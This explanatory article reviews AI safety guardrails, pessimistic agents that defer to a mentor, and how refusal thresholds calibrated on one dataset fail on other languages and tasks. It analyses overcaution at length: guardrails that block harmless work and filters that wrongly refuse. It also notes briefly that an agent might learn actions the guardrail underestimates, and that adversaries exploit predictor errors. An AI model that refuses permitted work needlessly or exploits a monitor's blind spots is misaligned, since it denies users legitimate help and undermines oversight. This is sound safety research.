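The true theory eventually has the largest weight, and from then on $w_*\tilde h \ge \tilde w \tilde h \ge w_* h_*$. The first inequality holds because no theory outweighs the true one, and the second because the guardrail chose the theory with the largest product $wh$. Dividing by $w_*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h_*$, which completes the proof.

In the backup example, the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.06, so this rule uses the "no backup" estimate of 0.6 and blocks the deletion. The proof doesn't give the number of observations the guarantee requires, so an operator can't tell whether it applies yet.

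An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it does. The general result covers that case. Let $\pi_*$ be the prior weight of the true theory and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha < \delta\pi_*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_* \le \max_{i\ \text{counts}} h_i$$

at every step and for every action. The proof uses a property of Bayesian updating: when the data come from the true theory, the expected value of $1/w_*$ never rises. This quantity starts at $1/\pi_*$, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise $w_*$ stays above $\delta\pi_*$, and therefore above $\alpha$, and the true theory always counts.

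This condition pushes the guardrail towards blocking. If the agent started with equal weights on its three theories, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The guarantee holds with a probability of only 85% at $\alpha$ = 0.05 and 40% at 0.2, and there is no guarantee at 0.5. Of these three settings, 0.05 blocks the deletion, while 0.2 and 0.5 allow it with little or no assurance.

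The problem gets worse as the list of theories grows. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, which has to be on it, but leaves less prior weight for each theory. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below one in 20 million, so a theory with a weight of one in 10 million can block an action by itself.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. There were ten arms, each with ten features that were either present or absent. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list, and each pull added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knew the arms' features but not the list, so it started with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely theories about which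 features were on it.

The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a single reward exceeded a limit. The researchers set this limit near the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling that arm caused an explosion about half the time. The setup mimicked a conflict between profit and safety, since the agent favoured arms with high expected rewards. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

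The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of $C$. One of them cheated by using the true theory. They plotted the results without listing exact figures, but described the pattern:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Near zero at low $C$, frequent at $C$ = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low $C$, frequent at higher $C$ | Generally lower than with the true theory |
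| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it at $C$ = 0.1 |
| Worst case, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, even at higher $C$ |
| Independent-data rule | Few | Low |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks didn't prevent deaths at $C$ = 0.1, because $C$ limits the risk of each step rather than of the whole episode. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. Keeping the risk for a full episode below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.2% per step. An operator who bases a threshold on the harm from one bad action should check how many actions the agent will take.

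The worst-case guardrail had no consistent advantage over the simple average. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it sometimes had more deaths and less reward than the average, and sometimes the opposite. It prevented deaths reliably only when $\alpha$ was near zero, where it rejected almost every action. The guarantee also applies only when $\alpha$ is near zero, because each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024. Any guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires it to be below 0.00005.

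A further test measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With large values of $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theory guaranteed. But at those settings, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

A computer can calculate every weight exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for theories about the real world. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the theories that count is much harder than estimating the weights. They also warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

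### Why overcaution is hard to limit

Evidence should eventually remove false alarms. To bring the probability of "no backup" below the 0.017 needed for a 95% guarantee, the agent needs evidence that is about 6.6 times as likely if a backup exists than if none does. Looking at the backup server might provide it. But if the only test is to delete a file, the guardrail blocks the test permanently because the agent can't get the evidence that would lift the block.

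Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of their open problems. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. For instance, a theory can match the truth in every situation so far and predict disaster the first time the agent writes to a particular supplier. No observation counts against it until someone writes to that supplier. The guarantee only requires the guardrail's estimate of harm to be high enough, so it doesn't limit how many such theories there are or how much useful work they block.

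In 2003, Gaskett similarly tested a learning method that always maximised its return in the worst possible case and found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Restricting the worst case to plausible theories is meant to avoid this, but the restriction has little effect when $\alpha$ has to be tiny.

### Learning from a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could limit overcaution by demonstrating harmless behaviour. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. When the agent acts alone, it adds world-models to a set, starting with the most likely, until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set. With the weights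 in the backup example, an agent with $\beta$ = 0.8 would consider two theories and one with $\beta$ = 0.95 all three.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent

1. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights;
2. calculates $X$, the reward it would expect from following that mentor in that world;
3. calculates $Y$, the worst-case reward of its own best policy;
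4. hands over the decision if $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is positive random noise, or if $Y = 0$.

The agent asks its mentor more often when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. If every option looks disastrous in some plausible world, the agent always asks, whereas a guardrail can only block.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

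Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, within a broad class of events that a computer can recognise. The agent will probably never be the first to cause $E$, even if its designers never thought of $E$ or couldn't define it. The proof relies on a world-model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. While $E$ has not happened, the data can't count against this model, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps it in mind and avoids $E$. If the model has prior weight $w_E$, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

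$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

With a prior weight of one in a thousand, 95% assurance requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.995%. This is the same kind of condition as $\alpha < \delta\pi_*$, and it is equally strict.

The kind of model that protects the agent here also makes a guardrail overcautious. The proof applies whether $E$ is a catastrophe or a harmless novelty, such as the first message to a new supplier. The mentor can set a precedent by sending that message, after which the theorem no longer applies to it. But if the mentor ever causes a disaster, the agent loses its protection against that disaster too.

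A mentor therefore limits overcaution relative to what the mentor can already do. That may be enough for an agent that takes over routine work from a skilled employee, but it helps much less with research, where much of the value comes from doing things nobody has done.

The mentor only has to act safely, while the human reviewers discussed earlier have to recognise a dangerous plan that someone else proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a complicated route to disaster that they would never take themselves.

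They also partly address the problem of small priors. If the mentor makes all the decisions for a while, the weights at the end of that period can serve as the new prior, and the true model may have a large share by then. In the backup example, if "full backup" is true and its weight of 0.6 becomes the prior, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.03 instead of 0.017. An $\alpha$ that low still lets "no backup" block the deletion.

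These results describe what happens in the long run. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how many times the agent asks for help, and they present no practical algorithm for a capable agent.

### An honest predictor as the guardrail

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address how to estimate the weights in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language, given a fixed body of data. The training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from people's claims. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from skewing its estimates to bring about some outcome.

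An accurate predictor would give the deletion a harm probability of 0.081, the average over the three theories. Unlike the 2024 guardrail, this one doesn't search for the worst plausible theory, so any extra caution has to come from the thresholds.

The predictor can serve as a "confidence classifier" with two thresholds. It returns True when the probability is close enough to 1, False when it is close enough to 0, and Unknown in between, much as Chow's rule leaves a band for abstaining. The main worry is a confident answer that the evidence doesn't support. Let $Q$ be the predictor's probability for a statement and $P$ the exact posterior. For a tolerance $\rho$, an answer fails the test of "epistemic caution" if

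$$Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P < 1-\rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P > \rho$$

At $\rho$ = 0.2, the predictor fails the test if it puts the chance of harm below 10% when the evidence supports more than 20%. It doesn't fail if it gives 60% when the evidence supports 1%, because 60% isn't a confident estimate. The test therefore misses many false alarms, although it catches false reassurance. A predictor that gave 50% for everything would always pass, so epistemic caution is useful only alongside accuracy.

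For decisions about harm, the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Let $p_1$ be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and $p_0$ the probability if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge k$$

where $k$ is a chosen limit. (The paper calls this limit $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ that selects theories.)

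A guardrail that measures how much an answer increases the probability of harm avoids one kind of overcaution. Suppose a disease outbreak has a 2% chance of happening even if the system withholds every answer. A filter that blocked answers whenever the probability of an outbreak exceeded 1% would block all of them, but this guardrail withholds only answers that make an outbreak sufficiently more likely.

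Using log-odds creates a different problem. With $k$ = 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. It releases an answer that raises the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41, although this adds 100,000 times as much expected harm. Under the cost-ratio rule, the second answer is far worse. The paper limits the problem by rounding very small probabilities up to a floor before taking log-odds. With a floor of one in a thousand, the first answer would show no increase. The choice of floor therefore strongly affects how cautious the guardrail is, but the paper doesn't recommend a value.

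The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the safe choice, which is doubtful when a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed too many tablets. If the predictor correctly assigns a higher risk to silence than to answering, the difference is negative and the guardrail releases the answer. But for settings where abstaining carries risk, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of limit to a separate analysis.

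As with the bandit, a limit on each answer doesn't limit the total. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, a 0.1% risk becomes about 13%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment and also assumes that even an exact posterior would keep the system within it.

### Does the predictor converge on the questions it meets?

The claim of epistemic caution depends on an assumption about convergence. As training continues, the predictor's error on questions it meets in deployment must shrink:

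$$\Pr\bigl(|Q_t - P| > \varepsilon_t\bigr) \to 0 \quad\text{with}\quad \varepsilon_t \to 0$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training, and the probability is over deployment questions. Every failure of epistemic caution involves an error of more than $\rho/2$, so once $\varepsilon_t$ is smaller than that, the share of failures must go to zero too. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption.

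One reason to doubt it is that training reduces an average loss over training questions, and deployment questions may have a different mix. A type of question that the predictor gets badly wrong might make up 1% of training and half of deployment. Bengio and colleagues require training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm, which helps, but that doesn't ensure that the right questions about harm are among them. (The next section reviews how calibration holds up under such shifts.)

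The paper acknowledges that convergence on average also permits errors on rare questions. If a service handles 100 million questions a day and gives a falsely reassuring answer to one in a million, it gives 100 such answers a day. Whether this matters depends on which questions they are, and catastrophic requests are likely to be among the rare ones.

The assumption looks weakest when someone is searching for errors. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. An attacker who finds a weakness keeps using it, so the mix of questions depends on the predictor's mistakes. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover adversarial questions.

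An operator can allow for errors of a known size by lowering the threshold, but as with Rothblum and Yona's formula, a large enough possible error makes the guardrail block everything. Uncertainty about the predictor therefore causes the same overcaution as small values of $\alpha$. Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still be wrong, because the data may lack the information needed to recognise a hazard.

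The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates one kind of harm. It bounds the chance of this by multiplying two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

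The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that misreads one warning sign may miss it with every user, which would make the full pattern far more likely. Neither number in the bound can be calculated in practice, though a search that found many dangerous predictors would show that the estimate was too low. The theorem also covers only the harm added by answering, so a system that always abstains satisfies the bound.

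*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments, and Cohen and Hutter's results are purely mathematical. The bandit is the only experiment in the three papers, and it used exact weights instead of a trained predictor. A natural next test would be to train a predictor on the same bandit, where researchers can calculate the exact posterior, and measure the predictor's errors separately on the most dangerous arms. On real questions nobody can calculate the posterior, so researchers would have to compare the predictions with actual outcomes.

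## Does calibration hold outside the data it was tuned on?

Calibration often doesn't hold on data it wasn't tuned on. A threshold that keeps errors to 5% on one set of questions can allow two or three times as many on another, or make a system withhold correct answers. The result depends mostly on how the new data differ from the old.

### Three ways data can change

Suppose the pharmacy calibrated its filter on last year's questions, all in English. If customers start writing in Polish, the inputs change. If more people who misuse medicines find the chatbot, and send the same kinds of harmful questions as before, the base rate of harm changes. If the pharmacy starts to allow overdose questions, the requests stay the same but the correct label for some of them changes.

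| What changes | Usual name | Effect on the scores' values | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | Wrong where the model was inaccurate on such inputs | Can get worse |
| The base rate | Label shift | All too high or all too low | None |
| What counts as correct or harmful | Conditional shift | Wrong for the affected requests | Usually gets worse |

Calibration can fail when the mix of requests changes, because real scores are right only on average rather than for each request. Suppose a filter gives slang and formal questions the same 20% risk score, but 30% of the slang questions are harmful and 10% of the formal ones are. With equal numbers of each, 20% are harmful overall, so the score is calibrated. If the formal questions stop, 30% of the remaining questions are harmful, but the filter still scores them at 20%.

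A system can exceed its error limit even when its confidence scores stay accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers whenever it is at least 80% confident, and half its answers have 80% confidence and half have 100%. Its error rate is 10%. If customers then ask only the questions it answers with 80% confidence, the rate rises to 20%. If the developer chose the threshold because abstaining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, there is no reason to move it, since every answer is still worth giving, but if the aim was to keep errors at 10%, the threshold no longer does so. This probably explains much of why a single threshold exceeded its error limit when Salem and colleagues added hard questions.

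A conditional shift is the hardest to notice, because the requests look the same as before. It can also make the ranking wrong. If overdose questions scored 90% under the old policy and the new policy treats them as harmless, they still rank above many harmful requests.

### When only the base rate changes

Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful requests in the calibration data and $\pi'$ the share in use. If harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as before, an old score $p$ becomes a new probability $p'$ through

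$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a filter is calibrated where 10% of requests are harmful and used where 0.1% are, the correction multiplies its odds by (0.001/0.999)/(0.1/0.9), or about 0.009. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.009 and the probability of harm is about 0.9%. A 1% risk threshold corresponds to an old score of about 0.53. The factor is the same for every request, so the ranking and the ROC curve don't change.

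If an operator skips this correction and blocks at an old score of 0.01, they will block requests that have a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful. That makes sense only if a missed harm is about 11,000 times as bad as a needless block, but the operator meant to treat it as 99 times as bad.

The effect on traffic depends on how well the filter separates the two groups. Suppose its area under the ROC curve is 0.98 and its scores, written as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width. For one million requests, with a missed harm costing 99 and a needless block costing 1:

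| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Block at an old score of 0.01 | about 241,000 | 11 | about 243,000 |
| Block at an old score of 0.53 | about 11,600 | 233 | about 34,600 |

Without the correction, even this very good filter is worse than no filter. It still catches 99% of the harmful requests, so an operator who tracks only missed harm would see an excellent result. It is easy to leave out the correction because developers collect harmful examples on purpose, as RISA's developers did.

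When bad cases become more common, a threshold tuned on the old mix can instead accept too many of them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some it can't handle. These out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test mix. At a share of 30%, a policy tuned on the old mix had a precision of 75.3%. Exact reweighting for the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

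Smaller changes in the harmful share matter much less. If it falls from 10% to 5%, a score of 0.5 still means a 32% chance of harm. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned classifier, and found that moderate changes in the mix of labels barely moved the threshold. The choice of system made a much bigger difference. At the same threshold on the FPB dataset, 20.5% of the labels that Jev accepted were wrong, compared with 7.9% for DeBERTa.

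### Early evidence

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They tested image and text classifiers, using synthetic corruptions to make the images progressively less like the training data. Uncertainty estimates got worse as the difference grew, even when the scores had been corrected on the original data. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, stayed comparatively reliable.

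Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied when a model should decline to answer. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When its own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A separate calibrator, trained to predict the model's errors, raised this to 56%. The calibrator's training data included the model's results on some unfamiliar questions, which helped even when those questions came from a different source than the test questions.

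### A benchmark with graded shifts

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under progressively larger changes in the data. The study involved no language models. Each method predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete, and gives an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

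In the mild shift, the test data were skewed towards one end of the range but still overlapped the training data. In the severe shift, the training and test data did not overlap in five datasets. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. In the other two, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the value being predicted changed, as when an air-quality sensor calibrated before December was used through the winter. The table shows how often the true value fell inside the interval.

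| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal, where it gave an interval | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

Under the severe shift, the 11 methods that always gave an interval captured the true value between 40% and 75% of the time on average. The weighted method did better because it abstained on 85% of the cases. But it was still unreliable on the concrete cases, where it answered only 3% and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

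The benchmark also included a case of extreme caution. On a dataset about ship engines, one Gaussian process gave intervals twice as wide as the whole range of possible answers. The intervals contained every true value but gave an engineer no useful information.

Tuning on the original data didn't help with the severe shift. Settings that improved results on validation data also tended to improve them under the mild shift (a correlation of 0.40), but there was almost no correlation under the severe shift (0.04).

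Calibration can fail without a visible shift in the data if the calibration cases are too similar to the training cases. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on readings from jet engines that the model had trained on, intervals for new engines contained the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often than when they calibrated on engines kept out of training entirely. A chatbot developer would risk the same error by training on some of a customer's messages and calibrating on the rest.

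These percentages are weak evidence about language models, which train on far more varied data. But the results do show that a method can meet its guarantee exactly on familiar data without that success indicating how it will behave on other data.

### Carrying an English threshold into other languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test with language models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They studied 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option in a decision, such as whether a request is harmful. For each model, they found the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English, then applied it to the same items in 13 other languages.

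| Language | Change in accuracy, all items | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell in every language, but on average only half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers (80%, down from 85%). Selection bias explains little of this. When Du and colleagues chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, accuracy was 94.9% in English and 92.5% in the other languages.

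Failures on safety tasks were much larger than the averages suggest. In Swahili, the gap between confidence and accuracy on these tasks grew by 11.6 points. On a human-translated toxicity test, accuracy fell by 37 points. English leaderboard scores are of limited use in predicting such failures. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

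Testing on machine translations can also understate the problem. On Tamil reading questions, the models lost 15.3 points of accuracy when humans translated the questions but only 6.2 when a language model did. A developer who uses a language model to translate an English test set will probably overestimate how safe the English threshold is.

A correction fitted in English can go too far in other languages. When Du and colleagues reused the temperature fitted in English for the other languages, it left the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

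*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) also chose thresholds on English data to keep the error rate at or below 5%, but the rate exceeded that limit in many languages. Thresholds chosen from about a hundred labels in each language exceeded it too, in 47% of trials on MASSIVE, a dataset of voice assistant requests. When the tuning set is small, a missed target is therefore weak evidence of a language gap, because selection bias alone can push the error rate over the limit.

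### Carrying a threshold to another task

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a much larger calibration failure between two sets of factual questions. They asked Qwen3 14B whether each of its own answers was true and converted the token probabilities into a confidence estimate, using Platt scaling on 500 TriviaQA questions. They then showed only answers with more than 65% confidence. If the estimate were calibrated, at most 35% of those answers would be wrong.

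On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, it answered only 21.2% but got 63.2% of those wrong. Under the study's scoring, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every NQ-Open question.

The actual error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the grading program accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A reviewer checked a sample and found that 40 answers marked wrong were right, 21 from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open. Correcting the reviewed answers did not change the overall findings.

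Several other studies moved a threshold between tasks. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) limits the risk of accepting a stretch of a model's reasoning that contains an error. *SCOPE* (2026) has a language model judge which of two answers is better and abstain when it is unsure. *CARE* (2026) limits the risk that a medical summary leaves something out. Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from one multiple-choice test to another and from one prompt to another.

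| Source | Tuned on | Used on | Risk limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* | Arithmetic | GSM8K (word problems) | 5% | 14.8% risk |
| | GSM8K | Arithmetic | 5% | 5.1% risk |
| *SCOPE* | An easier set of comparisons | Harder sets | 10% | Up to 20% errors |
| | Harder sets | The easier set | 10% | 3.5% to 6.7% errors |
| Salem and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | 10% | Llama answers 28.8%, against 69.5% with a threshold tuned on ARC |
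| | Default prompt | Prompt that asks for reasoning | 10% | Qwen answers 67.4%, with 20.3% errors |
| | Default prompt | Formally worded prompt | 10% | Qwen answers 90.0%, with 7.8% errors |
| *CARE* | One medical dataset | Another | 15% | At most 15% risk in 19 of 20 transfers, 15.5% in the other |

The prompt results come from the same model answering the same questions, so a developer who rewrites a system prompt may need a new threshold even if the users and their questions haven't changed.

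Some of the other failures that Salem and colleagues report are not really failures of transfer. Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold because they couldn't meet the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro itself, so they had no usable threshold to carry over. On TriviaQA, even thresholds tuned on that dataset led to no answers. The models' inability to meet the limit there is therefore a more likely explanation for why thresholds from NQ-Open were useless on TriviaQA than the paper's conclusion that the two datasets are incompatible.

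### Which way do thresholds fail?

A threshold tuned on one dataset can fail in either direction on another, usually depending on how difficult the new data is. It tends to let through too many errors when the system is less accurate on the new data, and to reject good answers when the system is more accurate. *SCOPE* shows both effects with the same set of tests.

One reason is that the share of right answers acts as a base rate. Suppose a model gets 80% of the old questions right and 50% of the new ones, and that right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before. The formula above then divides the odds by four, so answers with 95% confidence are now right about 83% of the time. If the model instead gets 50% of the old questions right and 80% of the new ones, answers with 83% confidence are right about 95% of the time, and a threshold of 95% rejects answers that are good enough to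 give. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which carried a confidence probe between languages, supports this explanation. Calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate, while the ranking transferred best between closely related languages.

The rule is only approximate. Confidence usually falls somewhat on harder questions, as it did in Du and colleagues' tests, which limits the damage. On NQ-Open, both problems appeared together, because the system's confidence also became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

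For safety filters, the clearest evidence is that thresholds can block far too many harmless inputs when applied to new data. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, applying thresholds tuned on one safety test set to another. The thresholds were meant to block 5% of harmless inputs. They missed that target in 9 of 16 configurations for a Qwen model, where the worst blocked 79% of harmless inputs, and in 11 of 16 for SmolVLM2, where the worst blocked 67%. An operator could not have told in advance which thresholds would meet the target.

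Some thresholds transferred well. *CARE* mostly stayed within its limit on new data, but only because its thresholds had started well below it. Such a margin protects against a shift in the data but makes the system more cautious on familiar data. The transferred thresholds were also inefficient. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces doubtful claims in long answers with vaguer ones. Its thresholds from LongFact, a set of factual questions, kept errors broadly in line with the targets on another set, FactScore.

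*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found almost no loss in performance when the threshold for one confidence measure, which checks individual claims for contradictions, was reused on a new dataset. Using one measure's threshold with a different measure worked much worse, even on the same data. A developer who changes the confidence measure behind a filter therefore shouldn't expect the old threshold to work, even if the traffic is similar.

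### Does the ranking survive when the probabilities drift?

If a model's confidence still ranks cases correctly on new data, an operator can send the least certain ones to a reviewer even though the scores no longer work as probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) is the strongest evidence that ranking can hold up. It trains models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right, then tests them on 13 datasets left out of training. All the models ranked the decisions well, but the best had a calibration error of 0.206, so its confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Similarly, under the severe shift, Lawal and colleagues' deep ensemble gave wider intervals where its errors were larger (a median correlation of 0.65), but the intervals were still too narrow, and only 60% of them contained the true value.

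Other studies found that the ranking suffers too. In Du and colleagues' tests, the average area under the ROC curve fell slightly, from 0.889 in English to 0.867 elsewhere, and in Tamil it fell from 0.895 to 0.853. Terven and colleagues found a larger drop between TriviaQA and NQ-Open:

| Confidence estimate for Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.779 | 0.648 |
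| A selector trained on 8,000 labelled answers | 0.852 | 0.787 |

The original estimate lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, while the trained selector kept about four fifths of its own. Both scored the same answers from the same model, so the method mattered more here than model size. Although the selector ranked answers better, 45.7% of the NQ-Open answers it released at the 65% threshold were wrong.

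It is plausible but not established that larger models keep useful rankings while only their probabilities drift. *Calibrated?* (2026) added medically irrelevant details about patients' religion or sexual orientation to medical questions. Several of the stronger models became worse at ranking their answers, while some smaller ones changed only a little, but GPT-5.1 improved. *CALIBER* (2026) tested models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on unfamiliar question sets, but it mainly compared training methods. At 30 billion parameters, the method with the lower calibration error was much worse at ranking.

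Even modest losses in ranking and accuracy can substantially reduce the share of answers a model can accept. If a new threshold were set for each language to restore 95% accuracy, Du and colleagues' models would accept 73% of answers on average, compared with 85% in English. In Tamil they would accept only 60%.

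## How can thresholds be adjusted when the data change?

When the data change, an operator can reweight the old calibration cases, adjust the threshold after each outcome, apply a separate rule to unfamiliar inputs, or label new cases and use them to choose a new threshold. Each method needs some information about the new data. Without it, the operator can usually stay within an error limit only by making the system abstain far more often.

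### Reweighting the calibration cases

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to changed inputs by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the share of such cases in the new data divided by their share in the old data.

Suppose 80 of the pharmacy's 100 calibration questions are in English and 20 are in Polish, but half of the new questions are in Polish. Each English question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each Polish question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the chatbot got 4 English and 3 Polish questions wrong, its unweighted error rate is 7%. Its weighted error rate is (4 × 0.625 + 3 × 2.5)/100 = 10%, which is the rate to expect on the new questions.

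To choose a threshold, the operator puts the weights into the formula for conformal risk control:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + w_{\text{new}}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha$$

Here $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the target. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. For a new Polish question and a 5% target, the rule allows one wrong Polish answer or four wrong English ones.

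If only one calibration question had been in Polish, its weight would be 50. A new Polish question would then add 50/150, or 33%, to the left side even if the chatbot had made no mistakes. No threshold could meet a 5% target, so the chatbot would abstain on every Polish question. The same effect probably explains why the weighted method in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark abstained so often under the severe shift.

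Reweighting needs no new labels, but it assumes that each question is as likely to lead to an error as before. It can't help if the pharmacy changes its policy on overdose questions, because that makes the old labels wrong. The operator also has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and any mistake in the weights carries over to the threshold.

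### Updating the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, doesn't require the operator to know how the data changed. It keeps a working target $\alpha_t$, uses the calibration data to turn that into a threshold, and adjusts it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{error}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the real target and $\gamma$ is the step size. For a chatbot that can abstain, the error is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right answer or an abstention. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, five questions might go like this:

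| Question | Working target | Outcome | Next working target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | No error | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | Error | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | No error | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | No error | 7.0% |
| 5 | 7.0% | Error | 2.5% |

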